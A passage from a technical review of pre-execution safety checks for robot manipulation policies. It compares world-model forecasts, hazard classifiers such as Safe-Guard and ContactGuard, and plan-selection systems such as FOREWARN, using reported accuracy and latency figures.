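where the subscript on the left stands for s − 1/T, until s reaches 0. Each step is a full pass through a large network, so the time grows roughly with T.

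A single step would be enough if the network could predict the direction exactly. But pure noise contains no information about the future, so the output with the smallest expected training error points to the average of all possible futures. If the glass stays up in half of them and falls in the other half, the average is a blurred mix of both. *DIDO* (2026) reports this pattern in robot videos. After one step, the static background was well formed, but the gripper and the object it handled were blurred, and their interaction emerged only over the later steps. A safety check that stops early to save time could therefore miss the interaction between gripper and object, which is where accidents happen.

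More steps produce a sharp video, but it shows only one possible future. If a model gives the glass a 10% chance of falling, nine out of ten generated videos show it standing. Generating twenty videos gives about an 88% chance of seeing at least one fall, but takes up to twenty times as much computation.

Engineers have shortened the delay considerably. *Efficient-WAM* (2026) reduced the video part from ten steps to two, which cut the delay from about 430 to 139 ms and lowered task success by only 0.8 percentage points. *DIDO* trained a one-step model to reproduce the output of a four-step model. Its delay was 108 ms, compared with 871 ms for a similar system that denoises in several steps. *EWAM* (2026) needs 258 ms for a chunk with five steps and 464 ms with ten. *OpenWAM* (2026) takes roughly 170 ms, and in its tests the robot stands still while it waits. The last two systems never convert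 the predicted latents into visible frames, so a check that needs pictures would take longer.

Delay itself lowers the success rate when objects move. Yun and colleagues added artificial delays to their policy in a task where the robot drops a ball into a moving hoop. The success rate fell from 77.5% with no added delay to 57.5% with 100 ms and 20% with 300 ms.

Task success also doesn't fully measure what is lost by using fewer denoising steps, because a policy can succeed even when its forecast is too vague to reveal a slip. But Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, compared hazard checks directly and found that two steps were as accurate as ten and added 29 ms instead of 121 ms.

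### Nominal and candidate-conditioned futures

A generated future can be nominal, showing what the policy predicts will happen, or candidate-conditioned, showing what one particular action chunk, the candidate, would cause.

The WAM in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* produces nominal futures. Given the observation o, it draws a future Z from p(Z | o) and then a chunk A from p(A | o, Z). For the mug, it generates a picture of the mug on the shelf and then works out commands that should lead there. If those commands would clip the glass, the picture does not change, because the system generated it before the commands.

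The same network that chooses actions can often also predict what would follow from a candidate chunk of actions. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) describes a model that chooses a chunk by denoising it from pure noise, and predicts the consequences of a given chunk by holding its commands fixed and denoising only the video. *ForeAct3D* (2026) instead feeds the policy's chunk directly into the part of the network that predicts the future scene.

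Some WAMs rule this out by design. *Motubrain* (2026) describes models in which the action part can read the video part but not the other way round, which saves computation. In such a model, holding the commands fixed has no effect on the video.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, expresses the difference mathematically. A predictor that does not receive the action has to average over all the actions the robot might take. No amount of training removes the resulting error, which equals the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | H), the amount that the action A reveals about the outcome Y once the history H is known.

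Suppose the policy moves the robot past the glass on the left or the right with equal probability, and the left path always knocks the glass over while the right path never does. A predictor given the action can forecast the outcome with certainty, but without the action the best forecast is a 50% chance of a fall, so one bit of information is missing. If both paths are safe, no information is missing and a nominal future is just as good.

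A model needs to receive the action to make such a forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong. Yu also shows that demonstrations alone cannot determine the effects of actions that nobody demonstrated, which usually include those that cause collisions. Hidden causes can also mislead a predictor. If operators move slowly whenever a mug is full, and the cameras cannot see inside it, the recordings will link slow movements to spills. A model trained on them might then rate a fast movement as safer. *Kairos* (2026) presents a WAM with separate video and action parts, but leaves to future work a direct test of whether changing the action changes the predicted outcome correctly.

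The benefit of conditioning the predicted future on the candidate action also depends on the check's other inputs. The risk scorer of Shan and colleagues takes every command in the chunk as input, along with the imagined images, so it would have some information about the action even with a nominal future.

### Prediction in latent space

A latent predictor forecasts features of the future scene rather than an image of it. This avoids the computation needed to render an image, and the model doesn't have to predict details such as wood grain and reflections. *World-R0* (2026), for instance, predicts the future state in one step, and a second network converts that prediction into an arm movement. The forecast is nominal because it is made before the action is generated. ContactGuard, one of the monitors Shan and colleagues compare with their check, predicts the visual features that a planned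 chunk of actions would produce.

However, latent models hide the structure that determines whether a future is physically plausible, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. A designer has to train another network to detect danger from the features, and if the encoder discarded information about the glass because it rarely mattered in training, no such network can recover it.

Latent predictors can also reach a low training error without using the action. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) explains that, in one common training scheme, the target features come from observations that already contain the action's effect, so a predictor can match them without its action input. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in a simple two-dimensional simulation, where the predictor responded to changed actions but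 shrank differences visible in the observations. A forecast with this fault would make a dangerous chunk look much like a safe one.

Liu and colleagues devised a test of whether forecasts depend on the action, which designers of other checks could adopt. From one saved simulator state, they run the original action chunk and four altered versions, such as one with the gripper command reversed. Let D(u, v) be the distance between the forecast for chunk u and the real outcome of chunk v, with 0 denoting the original chunk. If the forecasts depend on the action correctly, the matched sum D(0, 0) + D(v, v) should be smaller than the crossed sum D(0, v) + D(v, 0) for an altered chunk v. If the action has no influence on the forecasts, the two forecasts are identical and the sums are equal.

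### How errors grow with the horizon

Many predictors work one step at a time and use each forecast as the input for the next. An early error then affects everything after it. A simple model of this compounding is

e(k + 1) = L · e(k) + ε

where e(k) is the error after k steps, ε is the new error that each step adds, and L is the factor by which a step magnifies the error already present. Starting from zero, the error after n steps is ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), or simply nε if L is 1. With ε = 1 mm, the errors in millimetres are:

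| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1.0 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 16.5 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 16.0 | 87.4 |

With L = 1.2, an error of ε = 1 mm per step grows to about 87 mm after 16 steps, roughly the width of a mug. Halving ε halves the accumulated error at every step, but it only delays reaching 87 mm by fewer than four steps.

L depends on the scene as well as the model. A tapered hole guides a peg towards its centre, so small errors shrink and L is below 1. L is close to 1 for a mug that slides freely across a table, but it can be far above 1 for a mug on the edge of a shelf, where a few millimetres can determine whether the mug falls. Forecasts therefore tend to lose accuracy fastest in the situations where a safety check most depends on them.

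Measured errors sometimes grow more slowly. The forecasts of Yun and colleagues missed moving targets by 8 mm after 50 ms, 39 mm after 250 ms and 74 mm after 500 ms, so the error grew almost linearly. This fits L ≈ 1, as expected for a method that extrapolates velocity, because a slightly wrong velocity adds about the same error in every interval.

Training can also make L smaller. During training, Wang, Chou and colleagues have their network predict several steps in a row, using each forecast as input to the next, and penalise the error at every step. They also add random noise to the earlier states so that the network learns to continue from imperfect input. Some models avoid step-by-step prediction within a chunk, either by denoising all its frames together or, like Pan and colleagues' model, by predicting the end of the move directly. The recurrence then applies only if the system chains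 several chunks, although later frames are still harder to predict than earlier ones.

The most dependable way to limit this error is to restart the prediction from a new image. Restarting every four steps keeps the error in the example below about 5.4 mm, plus any error in reading the image. The visual forces of Abou-Chakra and colleagues use images to partly correct the prediction in every cycle. A pre-execution check has no later images, so it has to keep the horizon short. It can also approve a whole chunk, let the robot run only the first few commands, and then check a new chunk from a new image.

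If the arm is already moving, the forecast horizon must be longer than the time needed to run the check and stop the arm. For example, if the check takes 150 ms and stopping takes 250 ms, a warning about something 300 ms away comes too late. A short forecast also misses delayed accidents, such as a mug that the robot sets down off balance and that falls only after the chunk ends.

### What each kind of predictor can represent

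The speeds below come from different computers and tasks, so they indicate orders of magnitude and do not rank the methods.

| | Simulated physics with Gaussians | Learned 3D prediction | Video diffusion or WAM | Latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Explicit collisions, but mass and friction may be wrong | Learned from data; some models also predict touch | Visible only through its effect on the image, and blurred if denoising stops early | Present only if the features encode it |
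| Hidden objects | An object stays in the simulation when something covers it, but only if someone modelled it at the start | Depends on earlier frames and on the number of cameras | The model may invent or lose them | The same risk, and nobody can see the mistake |
| Soft materials | Rope works if a person marks it as deformable | Cloth and rope work when the training data include them | Can look right and still be physically wrong | Depends on the training data and is hard to verify |
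| Speed | About 5 ms per step | About 20 ms per step, or 200 ms per update from live images | About 30 ms for a small extra pass, up to almost 900 ms for a full forecast | Often a single pass with no drawing |
| Inspectability | Positions, contacts and forces in physical units | Positions, and images from any viewpoint | Images that a person can judge, without exact distances | Only distances between features, or the output of another network |

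## Scoring an action's imagined outcome before execution

Before the robot acts, a world model forecasts the action's outcome, for example as an image of a mug tilting in the gripper. Developers usually use a second model, a classifier, to assess whether the forecast outcome is bad. They collect actions whose real outcomes they know, run the world model on each one, and train the classifier to distinguish forecasts for actions that ended badly from forecasts for those that ended well. For a new action, the classifier uses the forecast to compute a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the robot does not execute the action.

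The training labels determine which failures such a check can detect. A classifier trained on missed grasps may never flag a bottle in the arm's path, even if the forecast clearly shows the bottle falling.

### Checking a grasp half a second early

Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, built a check for the moment when a gripper is about to close. They tested it on a two-armed robot with three cameras, controlled by a policy that outputs action chunks. The check has four steps:

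1. Software scans the upcoming commands for the first one that closes the gripper. If there is none, the robot carries on without a check.
2. When the closure is 15 frames away, or half a second, an encoder turns the latest camera images into latents.
3. A world model predicts the next latent from the recent ones and the next planned command. It repeats this 30 times on its own predictions, which takes it to half a second after the planned closure.
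4. A linear probe converts the last predicted latent into a probability of failure, and the robot aborts the grasp if this exceeds a threshold τ.

The probe is a logistic regression,

P(fail) = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the predicted latent, w holds one weight for each of its 384 features, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Only the probe needs labelled data, about 250 grasp attempts per task. The world model trains on unlabelled recordings of the robot, which are much cheaper to collect.

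Zheng and colleagues ran 50 live grasps for each of four objects. When the score exceeded τ, the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open, then continued anyway so they could see whether the grasp would fail.

| Object | Failed grasps caught (recall) | Good grasps aborted (false-abort rate) | Aborts that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 (88%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 92% |
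| Box | 22 of 22 (100%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 76% |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 (86%) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 86% |
| Towel | 19 of 25 (76%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 95% |

Altogether, the check caught 82 of 94 failures and would have stopped 13 of 106 good grasps. It caught all 22 failures with the box, but that sample is so small that the true miss rate for the box could be as high as about 13%. The precision figures would be lower with a more reliable policy, because the one tested failed nearly half the time.

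They also tested whether the score depends on the planned commands or only on how the scene looks, by keeping the camera images from successful grasps and changing the commands. Substituting the commands of a failed grasp raised the failure probability in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. Starting the commands five frames early changed it by 0.05 or less on average. Repeating the first command throughout raised it by 0.87 in one task but by only 0.02 in another. The 0.02 rise is a weakness, because a gripper that repeats its first command never closes, so the grasp cannot succeed.

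The full calculation takes about 22 ms on a high-end graphics card. This fits within one 33 ms control period, and the gripper does not close until half a second later.

These results cover only the decision to abort. In real use, the robot would stop with the task unfinished, and another system would have to take over. A missed grasp is a task failure but usually not a hazard. The check also runs only before a planned gripper closure, so the arm could knock over a glass on its way to the cup without triggering the check.

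### Labels from recorded collisions and drops

Shan and colleagues check every chunk that their world-action model, WAtcher, proposes, and they train the check on physical accidents instead of failed tasks. Expert demonstrations contain hardly any accidents, so the researchers create them in simulation. Their software starts from a saved moment of an expert's run and alters the next chunk, for example by lowering the gripper's target into the table, opening the gripper before the object is supported, or widening the grip slightly so that the object slips. The simulator then executes the altered chunk and records what happens.

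Each window, meaning one scene with one candidate chunk, gets its label from the recorded events. It counts as hazardous if it contains one of the following:

- an unintended contact between the robot or a held object and anything else, with an impulse above 0.005 newton-seconds in one simulation step
- a fall of more than 3 cm within half a second of an object leaving the gripper, outside a planned release
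- a joint that comes within 2° of its limit or exceeds its speed limit
- a knife that touches a person's hand, or a sharp object that comes within 5 cm of a model animal

The altered commands alone would not be enough to assign a label, because the same movement can be safe on one table and cause a collision on another. Shan and colleagues ran two fixed action chunks in four scenes with 20 layouts each, and the arm made contact in 79 of the 160 runs.

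The finished dataset has 25,434 windows, of which 7,392 are hazardous. Collisions and losses of support each account for about 3,300 of the hazardous ones, but knives and other sharp objects account for only 126. A language model reviewed the 6.8% of cases that the rules left ambiguous. In a separate audit of 300 random windows, the judgments of two people who could not see the labels matched 95.7% of them.

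The contact rule has a strict limit, equivalent to a force of 1.25 newtons over a 4 ms simulation step, or roughly the weight of a 130-gram object. Many of the contacts counted as hazards would therefore cause no damage, and the simulation figures do not distinguish grazes from serious collisions.

### From imagined frames to one risk score

WAtcher's policy proposes 16 commands at a time. Its video model then runs again with these commands fixed and imagines, in two denoising steps, how the scene will look at the end of the chunk from each of three cameras. A small separate network called Safe-Guard takes the current images, the imagined images, the robot's joint positions and all 16 commands. It outputs a risk for each command, r₁ to r₁₆, and another for the chunk as a whole. The final score is the largest of these:

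ρ = max(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₆, r_chunk)

Suppose a held mug hits a glass at the ninth command, which gets a risk score of 0.7, while the other commands each get 0.05. The average would be 0.09, well below the threshold of 0.35 that Shan and colleagues used in their main simulation run. The robot uses the maximum, 0.7, so it rejects the chunk. However, this also means that one mistaken high score is enough to reject a safe movement.

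The score for the whole chunk covers hazards that can't be detected from any single command, such as an object that slips a little further with each one. When Shan and colleagues removed this score and retrained the network, it caught 91.7% of hazards in a test of 300 windows, down from 94.3%.

Imagining the outcome takes 29 ms and scoring it takes 3 ms, which raises the time per decision from 92 ms to 124 ms. After a rejection, the arm retreats a short way and the policy generates a new action chunk from fresh images. The robot stops after three rejections in a row.

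### Accuracy in new scenes and on new tasks

The main accuracy test used 1,352 windows that no detector had seen before, 613 of them hazardous. One trained copy of Safe-Guard caught 567 of the hazards and wrongly flagged 60 of the 739 safe windows. Averaged over three copies, its balanced accuracy was 92.1%. Shan and colleagues trained several other detectors on the same data and tested the trained ones on four further tasks that were absent from that data:

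| Detector | Balanced accuracy, new scenes | Balanced accuracy, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score trained on safe windows only | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Collision check with exact geometry | 72.2% | not tested |
| Small network with joint positions and commands, no images | 74.4% | 60.6% |
| Classifier on the policy's internal features | 81.8% | 66.4% |
| Version of ContactGuard | 87.9% | 70.8% |
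| Vision-language model with 8 billion parameters | 89.4% | 73.7% |
| Safe-Guard | 92.1% | 75.9% |

This table lists a modified version of ContactGuard, which predicts the end of the chunk in one step and is trained on labels for hazards instead of failed grasps.

Every trained detector did much worse on new tasks. Safe-Guard scored 75.9% on them, about halfway between guessing (50%) and a perfect score. It scored 92.1% on new scenes of familiar tasks, and the same software created both the training and the test accidents. In another experiment, Shan and colleagues left one way of causing accidents out of training at a time, then tested for it. Safe-Guard caught 61% of these unfamiliar accidents on average. It did better on collisions than on drops, catching 78% of table collisions but only 44% of gradual slips.

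Ten general-purpose multimodal models also classified 300 windows without any training on the task. Each model received the current images, the robot's state and a description of every number in the commands. The best, GPT-6.1-Sol, reached a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 94.2% for Safe-Guard. Some windows showed a robot cutting a vegetable beside a person, whose hand was in the way only in the hazardous versions. Seven of the ten models also flagged nearly all of the safe versions, so they seem to have reacted to the knife rather than the hand's position.

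These models did better with more information. GPT-6-Astra reached 81.0% when given the imagined frames, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and a few examples. On 200 windows from the new tasks, it scored 74.4%, close to Safe-Guard's 77.0%. General knowledge therefore seems to matter more on tasks for which Safe-Guard has no training data. But with these inputs the models took a median of 21 to 48 seconds per answer, far too long to check each one-second chunk.

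### Comparing the check with random rejection

A check that rejects actions can reduce accidents even if it picks the wrong ones, because each rejection makes the robot back away and propose something else, and a robot that moves less has fewer chances to hit things. To control for this, Shan and colleagues tested a system that rejected action chunks at random, as often as Safe-Guard did.

The comparison covered four simulated tasks, with 160 trials for each method. The policy alone had at least one hazard in 39 trials. Rejecting chunks at random lowered this to 35, while Safe-Guard lowered it to 13, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right chunks to reject. A perfect detector, which rejected exactly the chunks that replays showed to be hazardous, still left 5 hazardous trials because some accidents begin only after a chunk has ended.

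A larger run used 400 trials on the same four tasks, with the same starting conditions for every method. The share of hazardous trials fell from 27.0% with the policy alone to 10.8% with Safe-Guard. The version of ContactGuard tested reached 15.3% at the same rejection rate as Safe-Guard. Task success was 81.3% with Safe-Guard and 78.5% without it. On the four new tasks, hazardous trials fell from 29.8% to 17.3%, a smaller improvement that is consistent with the lower accuracy on those tasks.

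Safe-Guard also reduced the share of hazardous trials, from 25.8% to 11.3%, when Shan and colleagues retrained it for another world-action model, Fast-WAM-Joint. Imagining each candidate action's outcome took 45 ms.

A replay of every chunk proposed in the 400-trial run showed that Safe-Guard had rejected 79% of the hazardous chunks and 5.8% of the safe ones. It had caught over 92% of the hazards in the 1,352 test windows. Those windows came from deliberately altered expert movements, while the chunks in the live run came from the policy, so tests on artificial mistakes may overstate how well a check handles a policy's own mistakes. Hazardous chunks were rare, so only about one rejection in five was correct. In the smaller run, an unnecessary retreat took 1.4 seconds on average.

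### Why geometry catches collisions but misses drops

Robots have long used geometry to avoid collisions. Given the planned joint positions and a 3D model of the scene, software can calculate whether any part of the arm will touch something. Shan and colleagues gave this kind of check the simulator's exact geometry, which a real robot would not have, and added limits on joint positions and speeds. They set its safety margin so that it rejected about as many chunks as Safe-Guard did. The table shows how many of 400 trials were hazardous, grouped by the first hazard in each. It uses an earlier version of Safe-Guard, which left 39 hazardous trials instead of the 43 used to calculate the 10.8% figure.

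| Method | Contact | Loss of support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52 | 56 | 108 |
| Geometric check | 11 | 49 | 60 |
| Version of ContactGuard | 22 | 40 | 62 |
| Safe-Guard without imagined frames | 22 | 43 | 65 |
| Safe-Guard | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Geometric check and Safe-Guard together | 9 | 27 | 36 |

The geometric check prevented more collisions than Safe-Guard did, but hardly any drops. The planned joint positions show where the gripper will go, but not whether its fingers hold the mug firmly or whether the mug will stay upright after release. On a separate set of labelled windows, the geometric check had a balanced accuracy of 90.2% for contacts but only 51.3%, barely better than guessing, for losses of support.

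Rejecting a chunk when either check flagged it gave the lowest total, but only three trials fewer than Safe-Guard alone. On a real robot, the geometric check would have to use camera measurements, so the 11 contact trials are probably a best case.

Safe-Guard also caught drops less reliably than contact hazards. On the labelled windows, it caught between 86% and 95% of hazards in the contact categories, but only 71% of gradual slips and 71% of cases in which the retreating gripper knocked an object off its support. Both kinds of drop depend on small differences in grip or clearance that a low-resolution imagined frame may not show.

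Of the 39 hazardous trials that remained, 22 involved a dangerous chunk that Safe-Guard had wrongly accepted. In another 12, an earlier chunk caused an accident after the period the check covered, such as a badly placed object tipping over. Two hazards began during a retreat or a protective stop, and three remained unexplained.

### Staged accidents on a real arm

Shan and colleagues then tested Safe-Guard on a real UR7e arm, after adapting it with 258 windows whose labels a person had verified. They staged three situations with 20 layouts each: a bottle in the arm's path, a cup near the edge of the table, and an approach aimed 3 cm too low. They counted a hazard if the bottle toppled, the cup fell, or the force between the gripper and the table exceeded 15 newtons, a much higher limit than in simulation. Two observers judged the runs from video and force recordings without knowing which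 system was in use.

Without a check, 43 of the 60 runs ended in a hazard, compared with 6 with Safe-Guard, 11 with an adapted version of ContactGuard, and 19 with a collision check based on a depth camera. Safe-Guard raised a false alarm in 3 of 60 control runs without the hazard. The robot also completed its task in 44 of the hazard runs, up from 18, because it often found a safe way to continue after a retreat.

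The adaptation data were essential. A network trained only on the real windows left 23 hazards, and one trained only in simulation left 25. The staged runs are weak evidence of how often accidents would happen in ordinary work, since Shan and colleagues designed every layout to provoke one. In 200 ordinary trials across five tasks, the arm succeeded 148 times with the check on and 151 times with it off, so the check reduced task success little, if at all.

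### How much the imagined future adds

A world model computes its forecast from the current images and the planned commands, so the forecast contains no new measurement of the scene. A classifier trained on enough labelled examples could in principle estimate the risk from the same inputs. The forecast can still help because the world model has already learned from unlabelled recordings how objects move.

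Shan and colleagues measured this benefit by retraining the same risk network with different kinds of future images. In every case, the network also received the current images, the robot's state and the commands.

| Future images given to the network | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | none |
| Nominal future, from the policy's own prediction | 86.0% | none |
| Current images with the gripper's path drawn in | 86.2% | under 1 ms |
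| Current scene with the arm in its final pose, no physics | 86.5% | not measured |
| Candidate-conditioned future from a separate world model | 87.6% | 31 ms |
| Candidate-conditioned future from WAtcher | 89.7% | 29 ms |
| The same, with the arm hidden | 88.5% | 30 ms |
| Candidate-conditioned future from a much larger video model | 91.4% | 640 ms |
| Actual outcome from the simulator | 93.6% | not available on a robot |

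An imagined future conditioned on the candidate commands added 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a nominal future, which does not depend on those commands. Pictures of the planned path or the arm's final pose added less than two points, so seeing where the arm would go accounts for less than half of the larger gain. Hiding the arm in the imagined frames still left a gain of 3.6 points, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from seeing what would happen to the objects.

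The breakdown by hazard type supports this explanation. Predicting futures conditioned on the candidate action raised balanced accuracy by 2.6 points for contacts and by 7.9 points for losses of support. A checker can detect many collisions from the commands alone, but it needs the action's outcome to detect a slip.

The imagined frames didn't have to be accurate to improve the verdict. On a standard measure of visual difference, where lower is better, they scored 0.214 against the real outcome, while repeating the current image scored 0.236. Frames from the separate world model also improved the verdict, even though they scored 0.247, worse than repeating the current image. Like the Chamfer distance, this measure covers the whole scene, so a slipping mug hardly changes it.

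On the real arm, Safe-Guard used an imagined frame from 1.07 seconds ahead, although sample nominal forecasts blurred after about 0.3 seconds. Leaving out the imagined frames still raised the number of hazards from 6 to 13 in 60 runs. The effect was in the same direction as in the simulations, but there were too few runs to determine its size.

Zheng and colleagues compared ContactGuard with probes that used the same encoder and the same labels but no forecast. One probe received only the latent of the current images, and another also received the planned commands. The table gives the AUROC on the 50 live grasps for each object:

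| Object | Current images | Current images and commands | Predicted latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.829 | 0.875 | 0.960 |
| Box | 0.843 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Pencil | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.930 |
| Towel | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.904 |

On average, adding the commands raised the AUROC by 0.05, and using them to make a forecast raised it by another 0.05. The second gain came almost entirely from the cup and the pencil, with practically none for the box and the towel. Larger, nonlinear probes without forecasts still scored lower than the probe with them. However, the probes without forecasts learned only from about 250 labelled attempts per task, while the world model that made the forecasts had also trained on the unlabelled recordings. The comparison therefore shows that forecasts help when labels are scarce, but not whether they would help when labels are plentiful.

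Other evidence suggests a smaller benefit. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on current images and a second model that predicts the detector's features after the planned actions, then tested how well each predicted task failure on LIBERO's long tasks. The forecast raised balanced accuracy from 74.4% to 76.4% for one policy and lowered it from 83.8% to 83.1% for another. Raising an alarm when either score was high gave 77.0% and 86.5%, and the alarms came earlier. The labels may partly explain the small difference. Every failed run gets a risk that rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so the labels do not mark when an action went wrong.

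*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) passes a sequence of predicted latents to a failure detector. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.89 on LIBERO's long tasks, slightly below the 0.91 of a version of SAFE, which uses the policy's internal features and no forecast. On household tasks that averaged more than 8,000 simulation steps, Foresight scored higher, at 0.76 to SAFE's 0.72. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the forecast's effect. Extracting Foresight's features took 183 ms, about eight times as long as ContactGuard's full check, though on different hardware.

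*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks a planned chunk of actions without forecasting its outcome. A large pretrained network processes the instruction, images, robot state and planned chunk, and a small classifier then estimates whether the chunk is valid. If it isn't, the policy generates another, up to a limit of five. If all five fail, the robot executes the one with the best predicted value, so the check never prevents the robot from acting.

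The labels come from a critic, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate how well a run will go from a given state. A chunk gets a low value if it leaves the robot worse off by this estimate, with an extra penalty if the run fails soon afterwards. In simplified form, the value is

A = rewards during the chunk + H · V(after) − V(before) − failure penalty

where V is the critic's estimate and H is 0 if the chunk causes a collision or a drop, and 1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues scaled these values separately for each task and labelled a chunk invalid if its value was below −0.21. This gave them almost 1.3 million labelled chunks, about fifty times as many windows as Shan and colleagues had.

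On held-out chunks, Pre-VLA accepted 2.0% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones, a balanced accuracy of about 96.5%. This is higher than any figure for Safe-Guard, but it measures agreement with the critic, which can label a chunk invalid just for making poor progress. Sun and colleagues describe a test set with 20% invalid chunks, but their reported precision of 72% would require about 11%. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the share of invalid chunks.

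Pre-VLA raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6% across four groups of tasks, with 10,000 simulated episodes per group. Picking randomly among several generated chunks didn't consistently improve results, so the classifier's choices mattered here too. Each check took 184 ms on average, and the time per step rose from 614 to 1,098 ms, mainly because the policy had to generate extra chunks. Sun and colleagues didn't count collisions or drops in these episodes, so the effect on hazards is unknown.

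Pre-VLA shows that a check can improve task success without generating a future scene. Learned prediction may still have helped, because Pre-VLA's pretrained network builds on WorldVLA, which combines actions with world modelling. Nobody has tested Pre-VLA on the hazards that Shan and colleagues recorded. The nearest available comparison is Safe-Guard without imagined frames, which reduced hazardous trials from 108 to 67 of 400 in their main run. Adding the frames reduced them to 43. Scoring the current scene and the commands therefore accounted for about 63% of the total reduction.

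## Replacing an unsafe action before execution

Rejecting an action leaves the robot with an unfinished task. After a rejection, WAtcher retreats and requests another chunk from its policy, but the policy may repeat its mistake. A system can correct the action more deliberately by generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and running the best one, or by handing control to a safety policy, a second controller trained only to avoid failures.

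### Choosing among six imagined plans

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, built a system called FOREWARN that chooses among plans. It relies on the fact that a policy trained on varied demonstrations can often do a task in more than one way. In half of their demonstrations with a cup, the gripper took the handle, and in the other half it took the rim, with a finger touching the inside. Both grasps lift the cup, but only the handle is acceptable if the robot is serving water to a guest. FOREWARN makes the choice in five steps:

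1. The policy generates 100 plans from the current camera images.
2. Software groups similar plans and averages each group, which leaves six candidates.
3. A latent world model predicts the next 64 states of the scene under each candidate and passes on every fourth one.
4. A vision-language model turns each predicted sequence into a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
5. The same model receives the six sentences and a description of the task, and picks one as in a multiple-choice question. The robot runs that plan.

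The fourth step needs special training because an ordinary vision-language model cannot interpret a world model's latents. Wu and colleagues took a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, removed its image encoder and connected the world model in its place. They wrote descriptions of recorded runs by hand and trained the combined model to reproduce them. The recordings included the policy's failures as well as expert demonstrations, so the world model could learn from missed grasps.

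The resulting descriptions were correct for 82% of test runs. A version without a world model, which received the planned commands as text, was right 37% of the time. Wu and colleagues also gave the world model's predicted images to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, and its descriptions were right 35% of the time. With real images of the outcome, this rose to only 52%, so blurred predictions explained only some of its errors. It often misjudged where the gripper touched the object. Newer models may do better.

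### Changing the instructions

Wu and colleagues tested FOREWARN on a real arm with three tasks: grasping a cup, lifting a bag of crisps, and moving a fork into a bowl. They then changed the instructions to change what counted as a good outcome. The new cup instruction, for example, mentioned oil on the handle, which made the rim safer to grip. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task in a way that suited the instruction.

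| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Vision-language model without a world model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Success classifier on predicted latents | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The classifier used the same forecasts as FOREWARN and did equally well with the original instructions. With the new instructions it did worse than the policy alone, because it still favoured the grasps that its training labels had marked as good. FOREWARN describes each outcome in words, so it can apply a new criterion without new labels. This matters for safety because a grasp that is harmless in one situation can be dangerous in another.

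Wu and colleagues report 20 trials per method, but each success rate in their comparison probably comes from only 10, because all 30 rates are multiples of 10% and the stated error margins match 10 trials. With so few trials, differences of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance. The classifier's drop is much too large to be explained by chance.

FOREWARN can also judge a single plan, as a pre-execution check does. With the original instructions, it accepted 76% of the good plans and rejected 89% of the bad ones. With the new instructions, these figures were 73% and 78%.

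Each choice takes 3.7 seconds, but the world model uses only 0.1 seconds of that. The vision-language model takes 1.3 seconds to describe the outcomes and 2.3 seconds to choose among them. This delay is acceptable before a robot reaches for a cup on a table, but it is too long when the cup is already slipping.

### When every plan is bad

FOREWARN always runs one of its six candidate plans, so it helps only if the policy already produces a good plan some of the time. If each plan independently has a 30% chance of being good, six plans include at least one good one 88% of the time. If the chance is only 1%, that falls to 6%, and even 100 plans would include no good one 37% of the time. Better judging cannot help when every candidate is bad. A robot should stop in that case, but Wu and colleagues leave detecting it to future work.

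The FOREWARN paper attributes most of the system's failures to imprecise predictions by the world model, made worse by the small amount of training data. But its breakdown shows that the descriptions were wrong nearly as often. For the cup and the bag together, the world model's predictions were right in 78% of cases and the descriptions in 80%. For the bag alone, the descriptions were less accurate than the predictions. With the original instructions, the final choice was right in 93% of cases for the cup and the bag together.

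According to *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the outcomes of short action chunks often look alike to the model comparing them. The paper's system therefore feeds the last predicted observation back to the policy to get the next chunk, and repeats this to extend the forecast over several chunks. The longer forecast makes the differences easier to recognise, but it also gives prediction errors more time to grow.

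Choosing among candidate actions improves safety only if the score used to rank them reflects harm. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) describes a system that ranks the predicted outcomes of action chunks from an unmodified VLA by how far each chunk advances the task. A chunk that knocks over a glass could therefore still rank first, as with visual foresight.

### Running only part of a chunk

PAV, the method in *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses a forecast to decide how much of a single action chunk to run. It discards the rest, which the policy replaces with a new chunk based on fresh images.

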